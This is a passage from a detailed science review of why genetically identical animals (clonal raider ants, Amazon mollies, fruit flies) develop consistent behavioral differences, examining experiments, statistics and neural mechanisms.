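These correlations are modest, and the trials were only an hour apart, so a temporary state such as agitation could account for part of them. In both colony sizes, behavior was more consistent between the second and third trials than between the first and second. The first intruder may have had a lasting effect on the ants, as positive feedback would require, but three trials are too few to distinguish this from the ants getting used to the procedure.

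The study concludes that division of labor in defence increases with colony size, as it did for foraging, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. Rank correlations tend to be slightly lower in small groups even when the true correlation is the same. If the true correlation were 0.5, the expected rank correlation would be about 0.39 in groups of four and 0.43 in groups of eight. This gap of 0.04 could account for most of the difference between the second and third trials. The rise from 0.17 to 0.28 is larger, but the 0.17 is too uncertain for the rise to be strong evidence.

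Behavioral variation gives better evidence for an effect of group size. To check whether larger colonies varied more simply because they contained more ants, the researchers drew four ants at random from each colony of eight, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured the variation among the ants drawn. The 95 percent range for these simulated colonies was 0.92 to 1.17, while the real colonies of four averaged 0.82. However, that average has a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.98, which is inside the range. The researchers also found an effect of size (p = 0.031) using a separate statistical model that allowed for the colonies' overall level of aggression. Together, the two checks make the effect likely, but not certain.

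### Why encounters matter

An ant might sting the intruder often because it moves around more and keeps running into it, not because it is more sensitive. Movement did matter to some extent, as ants that had explored more of the dish during the first hour met the first intruder more often. The researchers therefore divided stinging attempts by encounters to estimate how likely an ant was to attack once it had made contact. At that point every ant in the colony faces the same object, so an ant that attacks more readily has a lower threshold in the fixed-threshold model.

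The correction is incomplete. The researchers gave a score of 0 to ants that never met the intruder, so an ant that always stayed in the nest would look like a consistent non-defender. The duration term also isn't divided by encounters. If the top-scoring ant had met the intruder twice as often and behaved the same way each time, its score would have risen from 4.66 to about 5.16. This second problem is probably minor, because the results were similar when the researchers used only attempts per encounter.

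A stricter measurement would also vary the strength of the stimulus. If one ant attacks in 70 percent of encounters and another in 30 percent, the first may respond to weaker signals, or it may be more aggressive once it has recognized a threat. The ants were also together in the dish, so an ant that joins an attack may be responding to alarmed nestmates as well as to the intruder.

Once they made contact, explorers were no more likely to attack than other ants (p = 0.136), and neither of two measures of activity predicted the defence score, although one came fairly close (p = 0.072). In other animals, including some ants, bold explorers also tend to be aggressive. The researchers suggest that differences in genes, age or body type may partly explain this association in social insects, because it did not appear in an experiment that held these constant. A clone's readiness to defend the nest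 is therefore not just a by-product of being active.

Colonies with pupae made about 49 more stinging attempts than colonies without brood, but their ants did not differ more from one another in defence. The researchers interpret this as a response by the whole colony to brood in which it has invested about 20 days of care.

### Thresholds in another clonal ant

Hasegawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers*, used a graded stimulus to measure response thresholds in a different species, *Strumigenys membranifera*, a tiny ant whose queens produce daughters without mating. They offered 82 workers increasingly strong sugar solutions, from plain water to 10 percent, and recorded the weakest one each worker drank within a minute. Every worker that accepted one concentration also accepted all the stronger ones tested, as expected of a threshold.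 The thresholds varied widely within each of the two colonies.

The two colonies contained workers of different ages, though, and age probably affects their thresholds. Seven workers that emerged during the study all refused even the 10 percent solution, which suggests that thresholds start high and fall with age. Some of the variation may therefore come from age differences, which the clonal raider ant experiments excluded.

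A month later, the team remeasured the thresholds of 16 workers from one colony. Nine were unchanged, three were higher and four were lower. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the ants' experiences changed their thresholds through epigenetic marks, but they did not examine any such marks. They also did not test each ant twice on the same day, so they cannot say how many of the seven changes were measurement error. The nine unchanged thresholds are at least compatible with the fixed-threshold model, in which thresholds must last for weeks.

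Ravary, Lecoutey and colleagues reported in 2007 that individual experience alone could produce a lasting division of labor in clonal raider ants. Hasegawa and colleagues object that the ants might not have been true clones. In *Strumigenys membranifera*, only queens lay eggs, so the workers of a single-queen colony are all sisters. In the clonal raider ant, every worker can found its own line of descent within the colony, and each line accumulates its own mutations. If two workers' lines separated five generations ago, ten rounds of reproduction lie between them, compared with two for sisters. The 2007 experiment did not include a genetic check.

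The objection is correct in principle, but mutations seem unlikely to be the main explanation. New mutations are few and most don't affect behavior, yet division of labor appears in colony after colony of clones. For mutations to explain this, variants that affect foraging or aggression would have to be common in the stock colonies. Researchers could test this by raising the daughters of persistent foragers and persistent nurses under the same conditions. The daughters should tend to take after their mothers if mutations caused the mothers' roles, but not if chance events in the mothers' own development did.

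### Differences in the brain

If thresholds differ between clones, something in the ants' bodies must differ too. Frank, Lopes and colleagues found a possible physical difference while making a standard brain map for other researchers, described in *A reference brain for the clonal raider ant*. They took 40 line B ants of the same age and stained a protein found at synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They then imaged each brain in three dimensions and aligned the images by computer to produce an average.

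The individual brains varied considerably. According to Rockefeller University's *A new reference brain could make the clonal raider ant a go-to*, some fitted into a single camera image while others needed four. The mushroom bodies, regions involved in learning and memory, tilted left in half of the ants and right in the other half. Lopes said the team knew of no earlier description of such a tilt in any insect.

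One would expect an even split if chance decided the direction separately in each ant. With 40 ants, chance would usually give between 14 and 26 left-tilted brains. Variation in brain size is more puzzling, because in other ants it tends to accompany variation in body size, and clonal raider ants are all nearly the same size.

Small differences in upbringing could be part of the answer. Piekarski and colleagues varied the food, temperature and caregivers of line B larvae, and all three affected adult body size. Larger adults were more likely to be intercastes, which forage less than regular workers. At a given body size, rearing conditions did not affect the odds of becoming an intercaste. Early conditions can therefore affect a clone's work by changing its body size. It remains unclear whether the much smaller differences between larvae in one pile have similar effects on the brain.

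The reference-brain study did not establish a link between these differences and behavior. Frank and colleagues write only that the variability "raises the possibility" of one. The tilt seems unlikely to decide by itself who forages, since it would sort a colony into two equal halves, whereas the ants' time outside the nest varies by degrees. A brain that is roughly the mirror image of another might also work just as well and affect only something like the direction in which an ant prefers to turn. (In fruit flies, researchers have tied a left-right asymmetry in the brain to differences in individual behavior.)

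To test whether brain size is linked to foraging, researchers could track the ants through a brood-care phase and then image their brains. A correlation would not show which causes the other, because weeks of foraging might change the brain. Comparing newly emerged ants with older ones would help, because if brains vary as much on the first day of adult life as they do later, the ants' work cannot be the source of that variation.

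## Amazon mollies: individual differences from the first day of life

Clonal raider ants of the same age still grow up in a pile of larvae, where some may get more food than others. Researchers can control the environment of the Amazon molly, *Poecilia formosa*, much earlier by moving each newborn fish into its own tank within hours of birth. They then film it from that point on to see when the differences between clones begin.

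### A fish that clones itself

The Amazon molly lives in brackish water along the Gulf of Mexico. According to *Differences in Parasite Infection Status and Behavior Between a Clonal Fish*, the species probably began about 100,000 years ago, when an Atlantic molly mated with a sailfin molly. In most animals, the two copies of each chromosome pair up and exchange pieces while an egg forms, and the egg receives a new mixture of half the mother's DNA. *Achiasmatic meiosis in the unisexual Amazon molly, Poecilia formosa* reports that the molly's egg cells prepare for this step, but the chromosomes don't pair up or exchange pieces. The egg therefore keeps the mother's complete genome. Sperm from a male of either parent species starts the egg's development but contributes no DNA, apart from rare fragments.

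A female gives birth to roughly 8 to 30 live young within minutes of one another, usually around dawn. She doesn't care for them, so isolating a newborn doesn't deprive it of parental care. Because total isolation can make some fish behave abnormally, researchers in the molly experiments let water pass between the tanks so that the fish can smell one another.

### Individuality without company

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested two common ideas. Under the standard model, clones raised alone in identical tanks should hardly differ. The second idea was that individuality comes from social interactions, for example through dominance hierarchies, and should therefore increase the longer fish spend together.

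The researchers took 12 newborns from each of eight broods, whose mothers were sisters from a single brood. They put four fish from each brood straight into separate compartments of a tank, kept four together for 7 days before isolating them, and kept the other four together for 28 days before isolating them. At seven weeks of age, each fish swam alone in a round arena while a camera recorded how far it went in five minutes. The researchers repeated this every other day until they had four measurements per fish.

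| Days with siblings | Fish | Between-individual variance | Within-individual variance | R (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.52) |
| 7 | 31 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.57) |
| 28 | 32 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.51) |

Roughly 30 percent of the variation lay between individuals, even among fish that had never had a companion. Social contact did not raise this share, and the most social fish differed from one another the least. But the intervals are wide, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. All the fish had lived alone for at least three weeks before the test, so the experiment looked for lasting effects of company. It does not show whether mollies take on different roles while they live in a group.

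The original analysis adjusted for body size but matched the sizes to the wrong fish, as Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) acknowledge in *Author Correction*. Commenters on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, had alerted them to the error. The corrected analysis found that smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main conclusions did not change.

### Three ways individuality could begin

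A test at seven weeks can't show when the differences arose. Laskowski and colleagues set out three possibilities:

| Scenario | Differences on the first day | Later course | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present at birth | Already large | Persist | Influences before birth |
| Gradual | Absent | Grow little by little | Positive feedback |
| Abrupt | Absent | Appear at a particular age | A sensitive period in development |

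The 2017 result fits all three explanations. To distinguish between them, Laskowski and colleagues placed 40 newborns in individual compartments and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. They obtained complete records for 26 fish from eight mothers, with 924,000 pictures per fish. The other 14 records were incomplete because cameras failed or fish escaped, jumped into neighboring tanks or died. Including the available data from all 40 fish did not change the results.

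On the first day after birth, R for hourly swimming speed was already 0.65, with a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 0.80. Tracking errors probably don't explain this value, because the team checked and corrected every picture from that day by hand.

The fish also differed consistently on each of the next six days, and their speeds in the first week were strongly correlated with their speeds in the tenth week. The first day's R is therefore unlikely to reflect only a passing state, such as fright from the net, a possibility that one day's data could not rule out.

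The first-day result rules out the pure forms of the gradual and abrupt scenarios, since both start from fish that do not differ. Over the ten weeks, however, the fish's average speeds spread further apart and R rose. Laskowski and colleagues conclude that individuality was present at birth and then strengthened gradually.

The evidence against a later abrupt change is weaker. To estimate how the spread between fish grew, the team fitted a straight line to each fish's behavior over time. This method always produces a smooth curve for the spread, so it would hide a sudden jump. The correlations between weeks do not assume straight lines, and they show that the fish's ranking was never completely reshuffled. However, a sudden widening that preserved the ranking could still have been missed.

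### Widening without feedback

Biologists often interpret a fanning-out pattern like this one as a sign of positive feedback. Yet the pattern can also arise without any feedback.

Suppose that each fish has a starting value, a, and changes by its own amount, b, every week. After t weeks, the between-individual variance is

variance at week t = variance of a + 2t × covariance of a and b + t² × variance of b

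The covariance is positive if fish that start high also tend to rise faster, as they would under positive feedback. But the between-individual variance can grow even if the covariance is zero, meaning that a fish's starting value is unrelated to how it changes. If the variance of the starting value a is 1 and the variance of the weekly change b is 0.01, the between-individual variance doubles in ten weeks, from 1 to 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. The correlation between the start and week ten is 0.71, so early behavior remains a good predictor.

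The same imaginary fish also reproduce the study's finding that behavior predicts later behavior better as the fish age. The correlation between values five weeks apart rises from 0.89 at the start to 0.95 from week five onward. Neither the widening nor the growing predictability is therefore strong evidence for feedback.

*Time‐specific convergence and divergence in individual differences in behavior* points out that in positive-feedback models, behavior and some bodily or other state change together over time. Better evidence for feedback would therefore include measurements of both. Laskowski and colleagues looked at the most obvious state, body size, but size and growth explained less than 1 percent of the variation in swimming speed over the ten weeks. If feedback made the fish behave more differently from one another, it worked through something the team did not measure, such as hormones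 or energy reserves.

Feedback can also make animals more alike. *Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality* (Ehlman, Scherer and Wolf, 2022) presents a model in which the effect of feedback depends on how a trait affects fitness, an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. Individuals diverge if the fitness benefits increase along the range of the trait, and converge if they decrease. Under this model, the same fish could diverge in one behavior and converge in another.

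### More varied behavior before less

Ehlman, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental arcs of plasticity in whole movement repertoires of a clonal fish*, studied the variation within each fish, which is the other component of R. They filmed 45 mollies from three mothers at five frames per second, eight hours a day, for the first 28 days of life.

For every frame, the researchers calculated the fish's speed, its turning angle and its distance from the nearest wall. They also measured how each of these fluctuated on 25 time scales, from less than a second to more than a minute. Software then sorted the resulting patterns into 20 kinds of movement. To summarize how varied a fish's behavior was in a given hour, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

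H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the hour that the fish spent on movement type i. With natural logarithms, a fish that divides its time equally among all 20 types has an entropy of 3.0, while one that spends 90 percent of its time on a single type and splits the rest equally among the others has an entropy of 0.62.

Theories of development commonly predict that young animals in a stable environment start out flexible and become less so as they learn less from each new experience. The mollies' behavior instead became more varied until about day 17, then less varied. Ehlman and colleagues suggest that newborns may be cautious at first because small fish normally face many predators, or that their muscles and brains initially limit what they can do. The researchers call entropy a measure of plasticity, or responsiveness to the environment. Because they did not vary the environment,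 the result is stronger evidence about variety than about responsiveness.

The fish also differed in their average entropy, so a molly can have its own degree of variability as well as its own typical speed. Newborn mollies already differ from one another, and their repertoires keep changing for weeks.

### Growth and offspring

Differences in swimming might have no effect on how well a fish does in life. Scherer and colleagues therefore followed 34 mollies from three mothers for 280 days and recorded 152 broods with 2,522 young. (These are probably some of the same fish whose movements Ehlman and colleagues analyzed. The reproduction study excluded 11 females with missing or incomplete breeding data, which would bring the total to 45, and the two studies share the same set-up. They should not count as independent evidence.)

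In the first four weeks, the fish differed consistently in activity (R = 0.37) and in time spent feeding (R = 0.18). Later they differed in the average size of their young (R = 0.40) and in how many they had per brood (R = 0.18).

An R of 0.18 means that one brood is a poor guide to the next. But small differences add up when they recur. The females had 4.5 broods each on average, and if broods vary independently, R for a female's average brood size is

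0.177/(0.177 + 0.823/4.5) = 0.49

About half of the variation in average brood size would then come from lasting differences between females. Those differences partly involve growth and timing. Once Scherer and colleagues adjusted for a female's size when she gave birth, her age at first breeding, her mother, and the size of her young, R for brood size fell to 0.08. R for offspring size fell from 0.40 to 0.13 in the corresponding analysis.

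Early behavior did not directly predict reproduction. However, fish that spent more time feeding grew larger, and larger fish had larger young but began breeding later. Feeding and growth could form a positive feedback loop, but only if larger fish also fed more.

Scherer told IGB, a freshwater research institute in Berlin, that the fish "differ quite substantially in their biological fitness". The study provides evidence of differences in two components of fitness, but little about survival, because the fish lived without predators and received regular food. Leaving out the 11 females could also have hidden larger differences if some of them bred poorly.

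This study was also corrected. In *Author Correction*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2026) disclose that the published methods omitted nine days of tests. From day 29, they had measured each fish's activity in a new tank, its sociability and its response to an unfamiliar object. These tests could not have affected the early recordings, which came first. The researchers argue that the reproductive results are also sound, because every fish went through the same procedure. This rules out a deliberate difference in treatment, but fish can still experience the same procedure differently, for instance if one is more frightened than another.

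### Growing up with a predator

If individuality is largely set at birth, a strong shared experience afterwards should have little effect on how much fish differ from one another. Two experiments have tested this using the threat of a predator, with conflicting results.

In *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation* (Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues, 2024), young mollies could see a live cichlid in a bottle beside their food. Gallagher and colleagues instead piped in water from a tank where a cichlid ate a small molly of another species twice a week. The water carried the predator's smell and the alarm substances that injured fish release. In both studies, the researchers divided each brood between the predator and control groups.

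| | Scherer and colleagues | Gallagher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fish | 47 | 107 |
| Age at isolation | Two weeks | Day of birth |
| Exposure | 12 half-hour feeding sessions over four weeks | Continuous for four weeks |
| Recording | During those sessions | 12 hours a day |
| Average response | Less active, no change in feeding | Slower, more time near the refuge |
| Differences between fish | Stable and often smaller than in controls | No detectable change |

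Gallagher and colleagues point out that continuous recording gives better estimates than occasional snapshots. They also had more than twice as many fish. The kind of threat may also matter. When a predator is visible next to the food, every fish faces the same problem in the same place and may settle on a similar solution, whereas a smell that fills the tank doesn't focus their responses on one place.

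The gap between the groups in the 2024 experiment could also come partly from unusually large differences among the control fish. These fish saw an empty bottle, which was new to them, and Scherer and colleagues suggest that some may have found it more threatening than others did.

These controls became less alike in feeding time over the four weeks but more alike in activity. The activity trend is the opposite of what Laskowski and colleagues found for swimming speed. The later study attributes it to the fish becoming less active overall, which left less room for differences. So individuals do not always diverge over time, even within one species and one type of behavior.

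In the 2026 experiment, all the fish in the predator group shared one water system with one cichlid, and all the controls shared another, so any other difference between the systems, such as flow or water chemistry, would look like an effect of the predator. This weakness mainly affects the comparison of averages. Such a difference would distort the comparison of individuality only if it changed how much fish in the same system differed from one another.

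### Is individuality "seeded before birth"?

Gallagher and colleagues go further than reporting that the predator made no difference. They conclude that individuality is seeded before birth through causes other than genes. Their strongest evidence is a large effect of the mother. The team put 13 females of one clonal line to breed and divided the variation in the offspring's behavior into three parts, averaged over the 28 days. (The "within a fish" column below is what remains after the other two.)

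| Behavior | Between mothers | Between fish with the same mother | Within a fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimming speed | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| Time near the refuge | 2% | 27% | 71% |

For swimming speed, R depends heavily on whether it includes the mothers' share. R is 0.66 + 0.06 = 0.72 if it does, and 0.06/(0.06 + 0.28), or about 0.17, if it covers only differences between fish with the same mother. For refuge use, the two values are close, at 0.29 and 0.27.

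The researchers use the narrower definition when they follow R from day to day. R was then low on the first day for both behaviors and rose over the next four weeks. It passed 0.5 for refuge use but stayed below 0.2 for speed until after the third week. Taken alone, these curves resemble the gradual scenario more than the one in which individuality is present at birth.

The evidence that individual differences arise before birth is therefore mixed. Sisters swam at similar speeds, probably partly because of something they shared before the researchers separated them. But a shared influence can only explain why families differ, not why sisters differ from each other, and nearly all the lasting differences in refuge use were between sisters.

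The argument from predation is even weaker. If a predator's smell leaves individuality unchanged, the differences may have been set before birth, or they could have arisen afterwards from chance experiences or feedback that the smell doesn't affect. Finding no difference between two groups also doesn't establish that they are equal.

### Conflicting results about mothers

The large effect of the mother conflicts with the 2022 study, in which Laskowski and colleagues found no evidence that a fish's mother explained its speed. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that their larger sample let them separate the mothers' share more accurately. That could explain why the earlier study missed a modest effect, but it is less convincing for an effect this large. In the 2026 data, about 92 percent of the lasting differences in speed lay between mothers (0.66 out of 0.72). If that had been true of the 26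 fish in 2022, sisters would have differed very little in their typical speed, and about three fish per mother should have been enough to notice this.

The statistical method may partly explain the discrepancy. In 2022, the team compared how well models fitted the data with and without an effect of the mother. A model that already gives every fish its own average gains little from also including which fish are sisters, so this comparison could have missed a real resemblance between sisters. The mothers in the later study may also have differed more from one another. The 2023 reproduction study gives some support for an influence of the mother, since growth and reproduction varied among the offspring of its three mothers.

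Researchers do not know what the mothers pass on. Gallagher and colleagues tracked the mothers for a week before breeding and found that a mother's speed did not predict the speed of her young. Her identity also did not predict their body size. They suggest that mothers may pass on different nutrients, hormones or epigenetic marks. Mutations within the clonal line are another possibility, although a mutation that affected speed throughout life should also have made daughters swim at speeds similar to their mothers'.

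The variation attributed to mothers also includes the effects of everything else that siblings shared. Each female gave birth in her own breeding tank, and young from the same brood were born on the same day. In their analysis of speed, the researchers accounted for the time of year by sorting births into four batches, which improved the model. But these batches were coarse, so shorter-term changes in the laboratory could still contribute to the variation attributed to mothers.

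### The objection from unnoticed differences

The main objection to all the molly studies is that conditions could differ slightly in the hours before transfer, between the tanks or inside the mother. Bierbach and colleagues raise this objection and name slight variation in temperature, smells and food as possible triggers. The studies include several controls relevant to it, but none rules it out completely.

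**Before transfer.** Laskowski and colleagues had the same caretakers net each newborn and carry it in a small dish of water to limit its exposure to air. The young are born around dawn and the caretakers found them in the morning, so the time between birth and transfer was short. Even in that time, newborns sharing a tank can bump into each other, compete for a hiding place or flee from the net. The researchers accept that such experiences could explain both the differences on the first day and the divergence that followed. Varying the delay before transfer would test this directly. If early experience matters, fish that wait longer should differ more from one another on their first day alone.

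In most of these studies, the camera recorded each fish in the compartment where it lived, so slightly brighter light or a stronger current in one compartment would make its fish look consistently different from the others. Ehlman and colleagues partly addressed this by including the tank's position in the room and its water system in their analysis. The 2017 experiment controlled for it better, because every fish swam in the same type of arena with fresh water, away from its home tank. A lasting R of about 0.3 under those conditions can't come from the immediate surroundings, but it could still come from the seven weeks that each fish had spent in its own compartment.

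The reproduction study has the best control of this kind. Scherer and colleagues moved every female to a different breeding tank once a week, so each lived in about 19 tanks with about 22 males. The females still differed consistently in their broods, which rules out a good or bad breeding tank as the explanation. However, the rotation began only after the early recordings, and nobody in these studies moved the newborns between tanks during the first weeks of life, when differences in conditions might matter most.

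**Inside the mother.** The breeding females were of similar age and had lived under similar conditions, and in several studies they were sisters. This limits differences between mothers but not between the embryos of one mother. Amazon mollies do not feed their embryos through a placenta, so the young depend heavily on the yolk in each egg, and one egg may get more than another. Laskowski and colleagues found that body size on the first day did not predict behavior, as did Scherer and colleagues. This is evidence against yolk affecting behavior simply through body size, but it is little evidence either way on whether behavior is affected by hormones or by starting to develop a few hours before one's sisters.

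These controls make it unlikely that any large, obvious difference in conditions produced the results, but they can't separate developmental noise from small, unrecorded differences in the environment. For example, if two sisters receive slightly different amounts of a hormone in the egg, one researcher might call it chance and another a difference in environment. None of these studies measured the newborns' hormone levels or brain structure, which could help tell the two apart.

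## Fruit flies and nematode worms: differences traced to the nervous system

The molly experiments narrow down when clones begin to differ, but the researchers did not look for a cause inside the fish. That search is practical in flies and worms. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has only about 100,000 neurons in its central brain, and geneticists can switch chosen groups of them on or off. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has an even simpler nervous system. It can also fertilize itself, so its offspring are genetically nearly identical without deliberate inbreeding.

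An individual's bias and the spread of biases across a population can have different causes. A quirk of wiring can make one fly tend to turn left. A gene or brain chemical can increase the spread by making all the flies in a population more extreme, some to the left and some to the right, but that doesn't explain why any particular fly went left. Much of the best experimental evidence concerns the spread.

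### Flies that prefer one side

In *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2014) put each fly alone in a small Y-shaped maze and let it walk for two hours. A fly that reached the middle had to go left or right. The mazes were symmetrical and evenly lit, so neither side was more attractive. Cameras recorded 16 million turns by more than 25,000 flies, and each fly's turn bias was the share of its turns that went right.

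In each of seven fly lines, the flies turned right close to 50 percent of the time on average, but individuals were often far from that average. In Canton-S, a common laboratory line, 23.5 percent of the flies turned right more than 70 percent or less than 30 percent of the time. Chance can't account for this. If each turn were a coin toss, a fly's score over 400 turns would have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and 70 percent would be eight standard deviations from the expected 50 percent.

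The preference also lasts. The team kept the flies apart and retested them in a different maze between 1 and 27 days later, using 85 to 184 flies for each interval. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81 after one day and 0.57 after four weeks.

These figures are high compared with most estimates of repeatability (R), partly because each score averages hundreds of turns. If turn biases in Canton-S follow a bell curve, the 23.5 percent figure implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and R for a single turn is then only about 0.11. For a session of 400 turns,

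R of the averages = 0.11/(0.11 + 0.89/400) = 0.98

A single turn is therefore almost no guide to a fly's preference, while a full session measures it with very little error.

Buchanan and colleagues tested several mundane explanations for the differences in turn bias and found no support for them. The position of the maze made no difference, flies that could not smell varied as much as normal ones, and strongly biased flies were no more or less active than others. In a sample of 65 flies, only one of 28 measures of leg asymmetry correlated with turn bias, and that correlation was not significant after correction for the number of tests. However, with a sample of that size, a leg measure would have had to explain about 14 percent of the variance to pass the corrected test, so a small contribution from the legs remains possible.

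Genes don't determine the side either. The offspring of strongly biased Canton-S flies were evenly split. The researchers estimated heritability, the share of variation due to inherited differences, at −0.03 with a standard error of 0.018, which is effectively zero. Ten generations of inbreeding did not make flies more alike.

A fly's preference for left or right carries over between some behaviors but not others. Flies that favored one side in the maze tended to circle in the corresponding direction in an open arena, but circling direction was unrelated to which wing they folded on top. In *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) detected a slight bias to the left in flies as a whole, which is too small to show up in ordinary experiments.

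### A bias that drifts

Buchanan and colleagues write that a fly's handedness persists for its lifetime. Their own correlations support something weaker. If every fly had a fixed bias, and measurement error were the only disturbance, the correlation would be the same after four weeks as after one day. A simple curve that passes through both of their figures is

correlation after k days = 0.82 × 0.987^k

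On this rough interpretation, about 18 percent of the variance between flies on any one day is gone by the next day, far more than measurement error can explain. The rest declines by a little over 1 percent a day.

In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (2026), researchers tracked the change directly. They tested flies from ten inbred lines in Y-mazes three times a week for three weeks, and in every line the flies' daily scores wandered around their own averages. The team described this with an autoregressive model, in which each day's bias depends on the bias of the day before:

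bias tomorrow = φ × bias today + random step

Here bias means the distance from an even split, and φ is its tendency to persist. If φ were 1 and the steps were zero, every fly would keep its initial bias. The researchers estimated φ, the size of the steps and the initial spread separately for each line, and concluded that genes influence how fast flies drift.

Turn bias still counts as behavioral individuality because a fly's score predicts its score weeks later. But a single cause at birth can't fully explain the bias, because something keeps altering it in adult flies.

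### A circuit that changes the spread

Buchanan and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain that helps control walking. They first tested seven mutants in which this structure develops abnormally. Three of the mutations made flies differ more from one another in turn bias, and the other four had no clear effect.

A mutation acts throughout life and can disturb many things at once, so the team also silenced neurons in adults. They bred flies in which selected neurons carried a heat-sensitive protein that blocks the release of chemical signals. The neurons worked normally at 23°C and went silent at 33°C. The team moved the flies to 33°C only half an hour before the test. Of 30 groups of neurons, three increased the spread when silenced.

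The only cell type the three groups shared was a class of neurons called PFNs, which link parts of the central complex. This makes PFNs the most likely cause, but three other groups that included PFNs had no effect. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that different subtypes of PFN may have opposing effects, but they lacked the genetic tools to silence one subtype at a time.

This intervention shows that the spread of preferences can change within about an hour in an adult brain. It does not show why a given fly prefers the left, because silencing the neurons strengthened left and right preferences equally.

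How can the same treatment make left-turners turn left more and right-turners turn right more? Suppose each fly has a small built-in pull to one side and every turn adds random noise to it. The fly turns right whenever the sum is positive. With normally distributed noise, the share of right turns is:

| Built-in pull | Right turns when the noise has a standard deviation of 2 | Right turns when it has a standard deviation of 1 |
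| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to the left | 31% | 16% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to the right | 69% | 84% |

Halving the noise makes the flies differ much more in their behavior, even though each fly's built-in bias stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues built a more detailed model on the same principle, in which two halves of a circuit inhibit each other. Their written account is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, but in the simulations they plot, more noise reduces the variation between flies. They propose that silencing PFNs makes the signals behind each turn less noisy, but they did not test this by recording from the neurons.

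A fly's built-in turning bias may come from an asymmetry in its brain. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that certain neurons leaving the central complex have more output sites on one side of the brain than the other, and that this asymmetry predicts the fly's turning, though the evidence is correlational.

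### Variability as an inherited trait

In the maze experiments, flies varied more within some of the seven lines than within others. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, examined this difference in 159 inbred lines, all descended from flies caught at a farmers' market in Raleigh, North Carolina. They put about 110 females from each line through the maze.

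The lines differed strongly in how far individual flies strayed from the average turn bias (p < 0.00001), but not in the average itself (p = 0.85). In some lines, nearly all the flies turned left and right about equally often, while other lines had many flies that strongly favored left and many that strongly favored right.

The spread passed to the next generation. Ayroles and colleagues crossed two highly variable lines with each other, and two lines with little variability with each other, and tested an average of 183 offspring per cross. The offspring were as varied as their parents' lines. So a fly inherits a range of likely biases, but not its position within that range. Knowing a fly's line helps a researcher to predict how strong its preference will be, and is no help in predicting the side. (The crosses involved only four lines, and the team did not report a cross between a variable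 line and a uniform one, which could have shown how the two tendencies combine.)

The result also supports one explanation for the uneven findings in inbred crickets, which is that some inbred lines produce more varied animals than others.

The genes that make some fly lines more variable than others seem to act on particular traits. Ayroles and colleagues compared variability in eight traits, including activity, sleep and resistance to starvation, and found that a line's variability in one trait had almost no correlation with its variability in another. If these genes made development less precise in general, the lines with the most varied turning should also have varied the most in other traits.

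To find such genes, the team tested 1.9 million places where the lines' DNA differed and listed 36 associated with the spread of turn bias, each with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about 19 results this strong, so the list on its own only identifies candidates for further study. From these candidates, Ayroles and colleagues picked out *Ten-a*, a gene that helps neurons connect to the right partners. Only 12 of the lines carried the rarer version.

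Experiments on *Ten-a* gave much firmer evidence. Turn bias varied more among flies with two defective copies of the gene than among flies with one, and it also varied more among flies missing that stretch of the chromosome altogether. The average stayed the same. Buchanan and colleagues had also found greater variation in one of these mutants and in two other central-complex mutants.

To find out when the gene matters, the team reduced its activity for three days at a time by warming the developing flies, starting on a different day for each group. The spread increased most when the three days began on day 7, while the flies were pupae. At that stage the central complex is forming and *Ten-a* is normally at its most active. Warming flies that carried only half of the genetic switch had no effect, so heat alone was not responsible. However, the switch worked throughout the body, so the experiment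 can't establish that the change took place in the central complex.

Mutating *Ten-a* and silencing the PFNs both alter the spread, probably in different ways. The shape of the central complex varies visibly among flies with a defective *Ten-a* gene, so the mutation may create larger built-in asymmetries. Silencing PFNs in an adult leaves too little time for the brain to rebuild, so it more likely changes how strongly an existing asymmetry affects walking.

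### Uneven wiring and a straight path

To explain an individual fly's bias, researchers need to find a physical feature that differs between flies and predicts each fly's behavior. The best example is a study of the visual system by Linneweber and colleagues (2020). Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz cite it as evidence that chance differences in brain wiring affect behavior.

The fly walks on a platform surrounded by water, with two identical black stripes on opposite sides. It can't reach either stripe, so it walks back and forth between them. Some flies keep to a narrow, nearly straight path and others meander. When the researchers tested the same flies on three alternate days, the widths of their paths correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 between days. The offspring of the flies with the straightest paths walked no straighter than the offspring of those with the widest, and flies in two inbred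 lines varied as much as flies in an outbred one.

Linneweber and colleagues suspected that the differences came from a group of neurons called dorsal cluster neurons. Each sends a fiber to the opposite side of the brain. About a quarter of these fibers end in a visual area called the medulla, and the rest end in another called the lobula. During development, neighboring cells inhibit one another, and small random fluctuations help determine where each cell's fiber ends.

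That is enough to make the two sides of a brain unequal. Suppose each side has 40 of these cells, each with an independent one-in-four chance of reaching the medulla. Both sides would send 10 fibers on average, but in a typical fly the two numbers would differ by about 3. (Real cells influence their neighbors' choices, so this is only an illustration.)

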